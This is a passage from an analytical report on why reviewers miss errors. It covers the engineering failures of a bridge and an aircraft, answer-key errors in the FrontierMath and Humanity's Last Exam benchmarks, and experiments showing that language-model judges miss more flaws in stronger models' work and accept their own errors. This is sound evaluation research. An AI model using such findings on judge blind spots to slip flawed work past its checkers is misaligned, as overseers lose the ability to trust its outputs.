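Complexity still explains more of this failure than of the one in Florida. The bridge reviewer skipped a check he knew he should do, whereas the FAA and Boeing followed the rules for deciding how much of the aircraft to reassess, and those rules did not require them to reassess the sensors. More staff or less pressure might have led someone to notice the connection, but the rules still would not have required anyone to assess it.

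The panel argued that even if an aircraft is merely complicated, the aircraft and its crew together form a complex system, in which small changes can have very large effects. Methods that examine one change at a time can miss those effects. This explanation is plausible, but the panel's evidence came from one aircraft after two crashes, and the panel did not compare the certification of simple and complex systems.

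### Why disasters don't give error rates

Investigations of disasters can show how evaluators miss flaws, but not how often. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many flawed designs evaluators examined, including the ones they corrected and the ones that never failed. If reviewers skip a bridge's joints and the bridge stays up, there is no accident report to record the omission. Reviewers may skip joints just as often on ordinary bridges, where the designer is less likely to have made a serious mistake.

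Even if unusual structures fail more often, the checking may not be worse. Their designs may contain more mistakes, as large code changes may. If serious mistakes are ten times as common in unusual designs, checkers who catch the same share will miss ten times as many. A missed mistake may also be more likely to cause a failure in an unusual structure.

The Florida bridge also shows why counting failures underestimates how many errors reviewers miss. The FHWA found that four of the main span's joints were weaker than the code required, but only one of them set off the collapse. The FHWA calculated that the joint at the opposite end was even further below the standard, but it had thicker concrete around it. If the bridge had stayed up, all four weak joints might have gone unnoticed.

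Even a good safety record is hard to interpret, because crash rates are measured per flight rather than per evaluation. The JATR panel noted that there had been only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and gave the certification process some of the credit. But an aircraft with a flaw that matters only in rare conditions may make many safe flights before anyone discovers the flaw.

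### Planting errors in engineering work

*Human Error in Structural Reliability IV* describes a survey in which researchers planted several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and asked practising engineers to check the calculations. The researchers examined how detection varied with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking, and concluded that existing models of checking were too simplistic.

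Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied self-checking by having engineering students reassess their own exam answers, and studied detailed independent checks and quicker overviews by surveying practising engineers. Their models related the effectiveness of checking to the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They described the data as limited and the results as preliminary. Their models did not include complexity or novelty, and a low-rise frame is a routine structure, so neither study shows whether engineers miss more errors in unusual designs.

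An experiment by Savoie and Frey (2012), *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, comes closer. It tested whether engineers notice a mistake in a computer model while using it to improve a design. Engineers increasingly rely on such models, as FIGG did. The 54 participants worked at Draper Laboratory, a US engineering company, and had a median of 12 years' experience. Each used a simulation of a small catapult to try to land a ball as close as possible to a target. They could vary seven features, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and whether the arm was magnesium or aluminium.

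The researchers had swapped the masses of the two arms in the simulation, so it wrongly predicted that the heavier aluminium arm would throw the ball farther. They told participants to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them, and didn't mention the mistake.

Savoie and Frey randomly assigned the participants to two methods. One group changed a single feature at a time and kept the change if it helped. The other used a standard statistical design in which any two runs differed in four of the seven features. This design estimates the effect of each feature efficiently but makes individual results harder to predict. After the first result, participants had to predict each one before seeing it, and two judges later watched videos of their reactions.

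| | One change at a time | Four changes at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 27 |
| Identified the mistake | 14 (52%) | 1 (4%) |
| Looked surprised when the mistake affected the comparison | 85% | 48% |
| Looked surprised when it did not | 40% | 42% |

The difference in detection is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Knowing more about the catapult's physics also helped, but Savoie and Frey estimate that someone using the statistical design would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to offset the design's disadvantage.

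Their explanation is that engineers notice a mistake when a result contradicts their expectations. If only the arm changes, an engineer just needs to know that a heavier arm should shorten the throw. If three other features change too, the engineer has to estimate the size of all four effects and add them up, and is then too unsure of the total to suspect a wrong result. The participants' reactions fit this explanation. Those who changed one feature at a time were about twice as likely to look surprised when the mistake affected the comparison as when it didn't, while the other group looked surprised about equally often in both cases.

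Both groups in the experiment used the same catapult, simulation and mistake, so differences in the work itself can't explain the result. But the two methods differed in more than the number of changes. The statistical method gave participants its estimate of each feature's effect only at the end, when they might have forgotten what they expected. It also took more effort, and participants may have been reluctant to question its results because of its scientific reputation. The study covered one mistake at one company, and the participants were trying to improve a design. Engineers whose job is to look for mistakes might do better with either method.

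Savoie and Frey recommend that engineers who use complicated models also run a few comparisons simple enough that they can predict the results, starting from a case they understand well. This could help a checker with a complex design of a familiar type, but it would be less useful for a highly novel structure because there may be no well-understood case to start from.

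## Wrong answer keys in expert-written exams

Savoie and Frey planted the mistake in the catapult simulation, so they could count who noticed it. Exams for AI models contain more mistakes, and ones that nobody planted. These exams, usually called benchmarks, are sets of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. By 2024, the best models scored very high on many benchmarks, so researchers asked specialists to write much harder ones.

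These benchmarks also test the experts who write and review their questions. One expert writes a question and its answer, and others review them. If the reviewers approve a wrong answer, it can go unnoticed for a long time because few people can solve the question. Auditors have re-examined two prominent benchmarks and found far more flaws than early checks suggested. They looked only at questions that had passed review, so their results don't show how many sound questions the reviewers rejected.

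### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced it as the work of more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. A program compares the model's answer with the key, so nobody has to check a full proof.

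Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Besiroglu and colleagues also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, which revealed errors in about 1 problem in 20. They described this as comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Labelling a photograph is much easier than solving an advanced mathematics problem, so the experts seemed to be doing well if their error rate was similar.

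In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them thoroughly. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

The second reviewers in 2024 probably missed most of the errors. If 42% of the problems they read were flawed and they found errors in 5%, they caught about one flawed problem in eight. The estimate is rough because the collection was still growing in 2024 and the later audit may have counted smaller errors. If only half of the errors found in 2026 would have counted in 2024, the second reviewers still caught less than a quarter of the flawed problems.

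A reviewer has to solve the problem to confirm an answer independently, which may take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but the reviewer may miss the same mistake the author missed. Expertise in a neighbouring field may not help much. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and said that none was really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

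Capable models make this kind of checking easier. The answers are so hard to guess that if a model reaches the key's answer without having seen it, that is strong evidence that the key is right, unless the model and the author made the same mistake. If the model gets a different answer, a person can look for where the two solutions diverge instead of searching one long solution for a flaw that may not exist. In 2024 this would have helped little, because no model that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

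Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. The flawed problems had therefore made models look worse than they were.

### Errors by difficulty

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's changelog gives the number of corrections and removals for each group:

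| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) |
| Removed, as a share of all problems | 1.7% | 14% |
| Removed, as a share of flawed problems | 4% | 37% |

The audit did not find a higher share of flawed problems among the hardest ones. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the true share of flawed problems there could be somewhat higher or lower than in the other tiers.

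Epoch AI repaired nearly all of the flawed problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed more than a third of those in Tier 4, a difference much too large to be chance. Epoch AI doesn't explain it in the changelog. Perhaps nobody could establish the right answer to some of the Tier 4 problems, or the corrected versions would have been too easy for the tier. The first explanation would mean that difficulty makes errors harder to fix, even if it doesn't make them more common.

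As with bugs in code, the share of flawed problems depends partly on how many mistakes the problem writers made, so the similar shares also don't show that reviewers checked both groups equally well. The auditors may have missed some errors too. If they caught 90% of the flawed problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 60% in Tier 4, the true shares would be about 47% and 63%, and the hardest problems would be much less reliable than the table suggests.

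### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers more than a hundred subjects, although 41% of its questions are mathematics. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). The organisers offered co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes.

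A contributor entered a question, its answer and an explanation, and several leading models then tried to answer it. The contributor could submit a question with a short written answer only if every model failed, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 submissions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then suggested improvements, giving each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

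The reviewers mainly judged whether a question was precise, difficult and suitable for automatic grading. The instructions did not require them to verify the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions need graduate-level knowledge of a narrow topic, so a reviewer could follow the instructions and approve an answer without knowing whether it was right. The organisers relied partly on the public to find errors after release and rewarded people who reported them.

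FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientific research, then used experts and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid at ordinary temperatures, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

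In the organisers' own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The organisers had earlier hired students from top US universities to solve samples of questions from the whole exam. The first sample of 200 helped them find common kinds of imprecise question, which they fixed or removed throughout the exam. From a second sample of 200, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

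In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Sample from all subjects | An objection that survived discussion with the author | 15.4% |
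| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection that survived several reviewers and the author's reply | 18% |
| Organisers, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection from any one expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published research | 29% |
| Alibaba | All 2,500 | Any flaw or unresolved doubt, including some faulty explanations | 73% |

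Much of the gap between the organisers' estimate and FutureHouse's comes from whether a single expert's objection is enough to count a question as disputed. When the organisers applied that rule, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%, which nearly closes the gap given the 3.7-point margin of error in FutureHouse's estimate.

It isn't obvious which rule is better. Phan and colleagues point out that in several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. A rule that counts every objection would treat those questions as flawed only because the other reviewers didn't know about it. But an author has a reason to defend a question that may win a prize, and an outside expert may give way to someone who seems to know the topic better. Discussion with the author can therefore clear up mistaken objections, but it can also lead reviewers to drop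 correct ones.

Some of the questions are also hard to check against published research. The organisers deliberately included knowledge that contributors had gained from their own experiments, which the literature may not mention or may contradict. An auditor who finds a conflict has good reason to doubt the answer, but if the result is novel, the contributor could be right and the literature wrong. The auditor would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

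Alibaba's figure is much higher mostly because it counts every question that didn't pass unchanged, even if its answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues revised some questions only because the question author's explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. They also didn't try to repair questions in fields where they couldn't settle the answer reliably. They classed the answers as uncertain for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that didn't pass in physics, engineering and the humanities. Those may be sound questions that the auditors lacked the expertise to judge.

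In mathematics, about 37% of the questions that didn't pass had a wrong answer and 66% had a faulty explanation, so at least a quarter of them had a right answer but a faulty explanation. These errors don't affect models' scores on an exam that grades only final answers, but they suggest that reviewers had not followed the solutions closely.

Model scores from before and after the revisions can be used to estimate the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, which allows a better comparison with the other audits. Zhai and colleagues found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions, a gain of 38 points, and by 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If the overall gain came entirely from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation for the six other models in their results gives between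 24% and 29%.

That is close to the 25% and 29% for chemistry and biology, though it includes questions with correct answers but badly formatted notation, and leaves out any wrong answers among the uncertain questions.

Some revisions are also debatable. One question was about how often a language model should accept text drafted by a second, identical model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two models do their arithmetic differently on the hardware, which leads to different rounding. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could reasonably defend the original.

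The rise in scores may also overstate how many answers in the original keys were wrong, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which keys to trust. Experts made the final decisions, but if they gave too much weight to an answer that several models shared, the new key could count a mistake that models tend to make as correct.

### How selecting hard questions collects wrong keys

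HLE's entry rule would have raised the share of wrong keys even if every contributor and reviewer had been careful. When a key is wrong, a model is marked correct only if it makes the same mistake as the question's author. A rule that keeps only the questions that models fail will therefore keep almost all the questions with wrong keys and discard many with right ones.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions and 98% of the 50 with wrong keys. Keeping only the questions that models fail leaves 190 sound questions and 49 with wrong keys, so about 20% of the remaining keys are wrong.

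Reviewers can reduce this share, but the rule makes it higher to begin with. Suppose that, with or without the rule, they catch 40% of the wrong keys and never reject a sound question. The rule would then raise the share of wrong keys in the finished exam from 3% to 13%.

The effect grows as models improve. If models fail only 5% of the sound questions, the rule keeps about 48 sound questions and the same 49 with wrong keys, so about half of the questions sent to reviewers have a wrong key. Anyone who builds a new exam from questions that the latest models fail will face this problem, even if the experts who write the questions are as careful as before.

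HLE's finished exam could have a high share of wrong keys even if contributors rarely made mistakes. About 19% of attempts passed the model test. If models fail 98% of the questions with wrong keys, an error rate of 3.4% among all attempts would give 18% of the passing questions wrong keys, and a rate of 5.5% would give 29%. The true error rate may have been different, since contributors often tried several versions of a question and later reviews removed some errors.

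The rule may also have changed how people wrote questions. When several strong models all disagree with an author's answer, the author would normally have a reason to recheck it, but here the disagreement made the question eligible for a prize. FutureHouse thought this incentive had encouraged trick questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

Nobody has audited the roughly 57,000 attempts that didn't lead to a submission. Wrong keys should be rare in those attempts if selection explains most of the errors in the finished exam. If they are about as common in both, the contributors were making many mistakes.

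FrontierMath is better evidence about reviewers' ability. Its reviewers had to verify the answers, and the announcement doesn't mention a rule that models must fail a problem before it is accepted. The reviewers still approved many flawed problems. But without an equally thorough audit of easier problems approved by the same kind of reviewers, the 42% figure can't show how much of this was due to difficulty. The early comparison with ImageNet doesn't help, because the 5% estimate for FrontierMath turned out to be far too low.

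Wrong keys also distort how people interpret exam results. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a model answers 95% of the other questions correctly, about half of the answers marked wrong will be on questions with wrong keys. Someone who studies only those answers to learn what the model can't do will spend about half their time on errors in the key. Developers who choose the highest-scoring of many AI outputs have the opposite problem, because they select for flawed work that the evaluator wrongly passed.

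## Language-model judges on harder tasks and stronger models' work

Unlike an exam, most of the work that AI models do has no answer key, even one with errors, so developers often ask another language model to judge it. These judges are easier to experiment on than human reviewers because a researcher can have one judge read thousands of solutions, and can separately vary the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that produced the solution and the ability of the judge.

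Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models, all from 2024 or 2025 and much weaker than today's best. The open-weight models had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and called the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers chose eight solutions for each problem and producer, half correct and half incorrect where possible.

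### Harder problems and false alarms

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by how often the 15 models solved them. In all three subjects, verifiers recognised a smaller share of the right solutions as the problems got harder. The share of wrong solutions they detected showed no clear trend.

This seems to happen because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour Alice moved. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the small model's solution.

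Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning, and it found them in 39.1% of the false alarms in the hard set. That is a large share, but it leaves most of the false alarms unexplained, and the figure relies on one language model's judgment of another.

Comparing answers would also explain why detection didn't fall. Suppose a verifier accepts a solution only if the final answer matches its own, and it can solve 80% of the easy problems but 30% of the hard ones. It will accept 80% of the right solutions to easy problems and 30% of those to hard ones. But it will reject nearly all the wrong solutions to either, because two wrong answers to an open-ended question seldom match. On the hard problems, it will usually reject them without having solved the problem or found the flaw. A steady detection rate therefore doesn't show that a verifier can still follow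 the work.

This strategy fails badly when there are few possible answers. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts the half of the wrong solutions that give the same answer as it does. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues say this is why verifiers scored below 50% on the hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

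Some of the false alarms may not be errors. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the problems that few models solve are probably more likely than others to have wrong or debatable answer keys. One of the hardest problems states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether we can infer that they are reptiles. The key's answer is "uncertain", presumably because the stated facts don't rule out being both. A verifier rejected that answer in favour of "no", which is a reasonable reply to the question as worded.

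The models in the main experiment didn't do the long reasoning before answering that is now common. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested two models that did, the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode. Like the others, both recognised fewer right solutions as problems got harder, but they also detected fewer wrong ones. This result is probably a better guide to judging by current models than the main one, and it suggests that difficulty increases both kinds of error.

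False alarms are still a serious problem for the newest models in at least one setting. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that check the work of AI agents. The programs detected 79–96% of the flawed solutions but recognised only 21–70% of the valid ones. They recognised an average of 79% of valid solutions on tool-calling tasks and 40% on coding tasks. Valid work may have failed so often because whoever writes a checking program has to anticipate every acceptable solution, while a judge that reads the finished work does not.

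### Stronger producers and misses

The producer's strength had a much larger effect on detection. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once. Recognition rates were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with the producer's strength.

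Weak producers often make errors that a verifier can see without solving the problem. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there. When Zhou and colleagues had a model examine 98,782 wrong solutions, it found fewer contradictions, basic mistakes and missing answers in those from stronger producers.

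The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of producer strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may make similar mistakes, whereas Llama-3.1-8B comes from another company. Wrong answer keys would also exaggerate the drop. When a key is wrong, a strong producer is more likely to give the true answer, and the experiment counts a miss if the verifier accepts it. But detection fell with stronger producers in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers, including the two with long reasoning. It also fell when the verifier was a 235-billion-parameter model, and when the researchers told a verifier to solve the problem first or to check each step.

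An evaluator can therefore improve a weak producer's output more than a strong one's. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. The gap would narrow somewhat even if GPT-4o detected the same share of each model's errors, because the weaker model has more errors to remove. For example, if two producers are right 60% and 70% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 70% of wrong ones narrows the gap from 10 points to about 6. The rest of the narrowing in the experiment is consistent with GPT-4o's lower detection rate for stronger producers.

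Several 2026 studies found the same pattern with newer models. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used three language models to rate the answers of seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks. The raters had the most trouble verifying the answers of the most accurate models, and nearly all of the difference between models came from wrong answers.

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four model judges tried to identify AI-generated images that someone might submit as legal evidence. They caught an average of 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the stronger image generators. Detection exceeded 50% for only the two easiest generators. Each judge's detection rate varied about twice as much between generators as its accuracy did between kinds of image. The detection rate again depended heavily on which model produced the work, although spotting a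 fake photograph is different from finding a flaw in an argument.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could detect fabricated references. Two models caught 87–94% of the fakes made by altering real references, but only 72–73% of those GPT-5.1 had invented. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of its own inventions. As with the circuit bugs in *RTLReviewBench*, errors made by a capable model were harder to find than mechanical ones.

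A detection rate measured on one producer's work can thus go out of date when a better producer arrives, even if the judge and the tasks stay the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also found that stronger models' wrong outputs passed fixed checks more often. It recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the producer changes.

### More capable judges

If stronger producers make subtler errors, a stronger judge might be able to keep up. Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying solutions, but the benefit depended on the difficulty:

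- On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose almost in proportion to the verifier's own success rate.
- On hard problems, with an average success rate of 10–30%, it levelled off near 65% in mathematics and hardly rose at all in the other subjects.
- On easy problems, with a success rate of 80–90%, it rose steadily and then sharply once verifiers could solve about 90% of them.

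In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the small Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly all of them, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

The result on easy problems is surprising if verifiers compare answers, since a model that knows the right answer could reject every other one. Some verifiers may instead follow the producer's argument and accept it if nothing looks wrong. If so, a verifier that can solve a problem may still miss a flaw in the producer's solution.

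The 65% figure isn't a general limit on language-model judges, because even the best of these 15 models failed many of the hard problems. A current model could probably solve most of those problems and might verify solutions to them well. The leveling off could still recur on harder problems that today's models rarely solve.

How easy an answer is to verify also depends on the kind of problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Problems that were easy to solve were generally easy to verify. But relative to how often models could solve them, mathematics problems and logic puzzles were easier to verify than questions that depend on knowledge. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, while checking a factual answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Leike's argument that checking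 is easier than making therefore holds much better for some tasks than for others, even when they are about equally difficult.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from producers whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated ones. The most capable model available may therefore be a poor choice for checking its own work.

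The similarity could have had another cause, such as some models making more convincing errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepted 30% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 50% of its own at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

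A judge from a different model family can be a cheaper alternative to a stronger one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model of the same size but from another family was as useful as a much stronger model for identifying wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Stronger models did better on TriviaQA, where models have to recall facts without being given options. A judge from another family can't supply a fact that neither model knows, though it can reveal that an answer is doubtful.

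Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent votes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that adding judges could make a panel more likely to accept wrong answers. This is expected under majority voting when most of the judges would miss the error on their own.

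### Vaguer requests, with and without a reference answer

If verifiers reject right solutions because they can't solve the problem, giving them a reference answer should help. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that do office tasks by calling software tools. Five models produced sequences of tool calls for 3,808 task records. Six models, possibly including some of the same ones, judged these sequences both with and without seeing the correct sequence. The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

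Each task came in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions described the task more vaguely, but the correct sequence of tool calls stayed the same. A program scored the agent's choice of tools, the structure of the inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request the calls covered. The judges scored each of these as 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement was 100% minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's.

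The table averages results across the six judges. It leaves out the medium versions, because a check confirmed that they were harder than the easy ones in only 58% of cases.

| Producer | Easy, with reference | Hard, with reference | Easy, no reference | Hard, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 86% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 81% | 91% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 82% | 94% | 81% |
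| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 85% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Average | 89% | 81% | 90% | 79% |

Agreement was lower on the hard version than on the easy one for every combination of producer and judge, by an average of 8 points with a reference and 12 without one. On the hard tasks without a reference, the six judges' agreement scores for each producer were within about 4 points of each other, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to the leading commercial models. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling set mainly by task difficulty.

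The scoring instructions make this hard to interpret, because judges without a reference were to give full marks by default. A judge that gave everything full marks without reading it would show 95% agreement on work the program scored 0.95, and 80% on work the program scored 0.80. If vaguer requests lead agents to make more mistakes, this judge's agreement would fall even though its attention to the work hadn't changed. All such judges would also get identical results, whatever their ability.

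Verma and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions by changing the default score to half marks. On the hard tasks, agreement rose by 4–6 points for the two weakest producers and by no more than 1 point for the other three. If the judges had applied the default mechanically, their agreement on mostly correct work would have collapsed, and it didn't. But they may have leaned towards full marks whatever the instructions said. Pairs of judges gave the same score 93% of the time without a reference, compared with 79% with one. So part of the drop in agreement on hard tasks may reflect worse work from the producers.

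On average, the reference answers raised agreement by about 2 points on the hard tasks and lowered it by about 2 on the easy ones. Across all the tasks, they lowered agreement by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely and marked down calls that came in a different order but would have worked just as well. A reference is most useful when a task has one right answer, as in the mathematics problems, and can mislead a judge when a task can be done well in several ways.

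A further test casts some doubt on that explanation. When Verma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference from an unrelated task, its agreement on the hard tasks was 78.9%, the same as with the right reference and lower than the 84.6% it had with none. They take this as evidence that the model followed the reference too closely. But a judge that was comparing the calls with the reference should have done far worse with the wrong one. The lower agreement with a reference may have come from something else about the instructions for judging with one.

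"Hard" in this benchmark also means something different from complexity. A vague request can have more than one sensible interpretation, but the program accepts only the original one. This probably didn't cause most of the disagreement, because the program's scores matched a human annotator's 93% of the time on 120 of the hard tasks. Agreement also depended on how the steps of a task fitted together, which is a better indication of the effect of complexity. All the judges did best when one step fed several separate ones, and worst when several steps fed into one or when steps repeated in a loop.

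### What is hard for people and for models

Developers often assume that a language model can replace human raters if its scores match theirs on average. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and models also find the same items hard to judge. Eight people had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and seventeen open-weight models rated the same summaries.

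Cong and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being judged. They counted an item as hard if its ratings were far from the predictions. People and language models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but much less about which items were hard (0.15). Between just the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

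The estimates of hardness are noisy because each item had so few human ratings, and this would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same items. But noise doesn't explain why the differences depended on the aspect of the summary being judged. 75% of consistency judgments and 35% of coherence judgments were hard for models, compared with 51% and 57% for people. Judging consistency requires comparing the summary with the article, and the language models that reviewed papers for Alharbi were also poor at comparing separate passages. The largest judge here had only 14 billion parameters, so current models may do much better.

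This measure of hardness also isn't an error rate. If all the models make the same mistake about a summary, their ratings may be close together and the item may look easy.

*Can You Trust What You See?* measured accuracy and showed that people and models found different kinds of images difficult. People did worst on images of receipts and lists, with 61% accuracy, while the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, had its highest accuracy on these, at 90%. Several models had trouble with pictures of defective clothing, on which people did about as well as on the average image. A model judge therefore won't necessarily make more mistakes on tasks that experts find difficult, or be reliable on those they find easy.

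Current models show a similarly uneven pattern on long tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recordings of AI agents using computers. The 305 tasks averaged about nine subgoals, each depending on earlier ones. A judge had to review a whole recording, which could include hundreds of screenshots, and decide which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

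The table compares the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labelled the recordings independently. The scores give equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one.

| Judgment | GPT-5.6 Sol | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step was for | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
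| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model judged completion almost as well as a person, despite the length of the recordings. It was weakest at recognising that something couldn't be done, for example because a menu lacked the necessary option. That requires noticing that something is missing, which was also difficult for AI reviewers of papers. It is also a more subjective judgment than the others, and people agreed less about it.

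More reasoning made this weakness worse. The model labelled 9.7% of the cases as impossible with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most, while people labelled 15.3% that way. Larger judges did better, but most of the gain came between the smallest and middle GPT-5.6 models. The average score across the four judgments was 75.7 for the smallest model, 80.9 for the middle one and 82.0 for the largest.

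### Unfamiliar producers, questions and formats

Results on task difficulty and producer strength are weak evidence about novelty, which experimenters rarely vary. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing it. The paper studied judges given extra training on examples of good and bad judgments. A judge saw two solutions from the same producer, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

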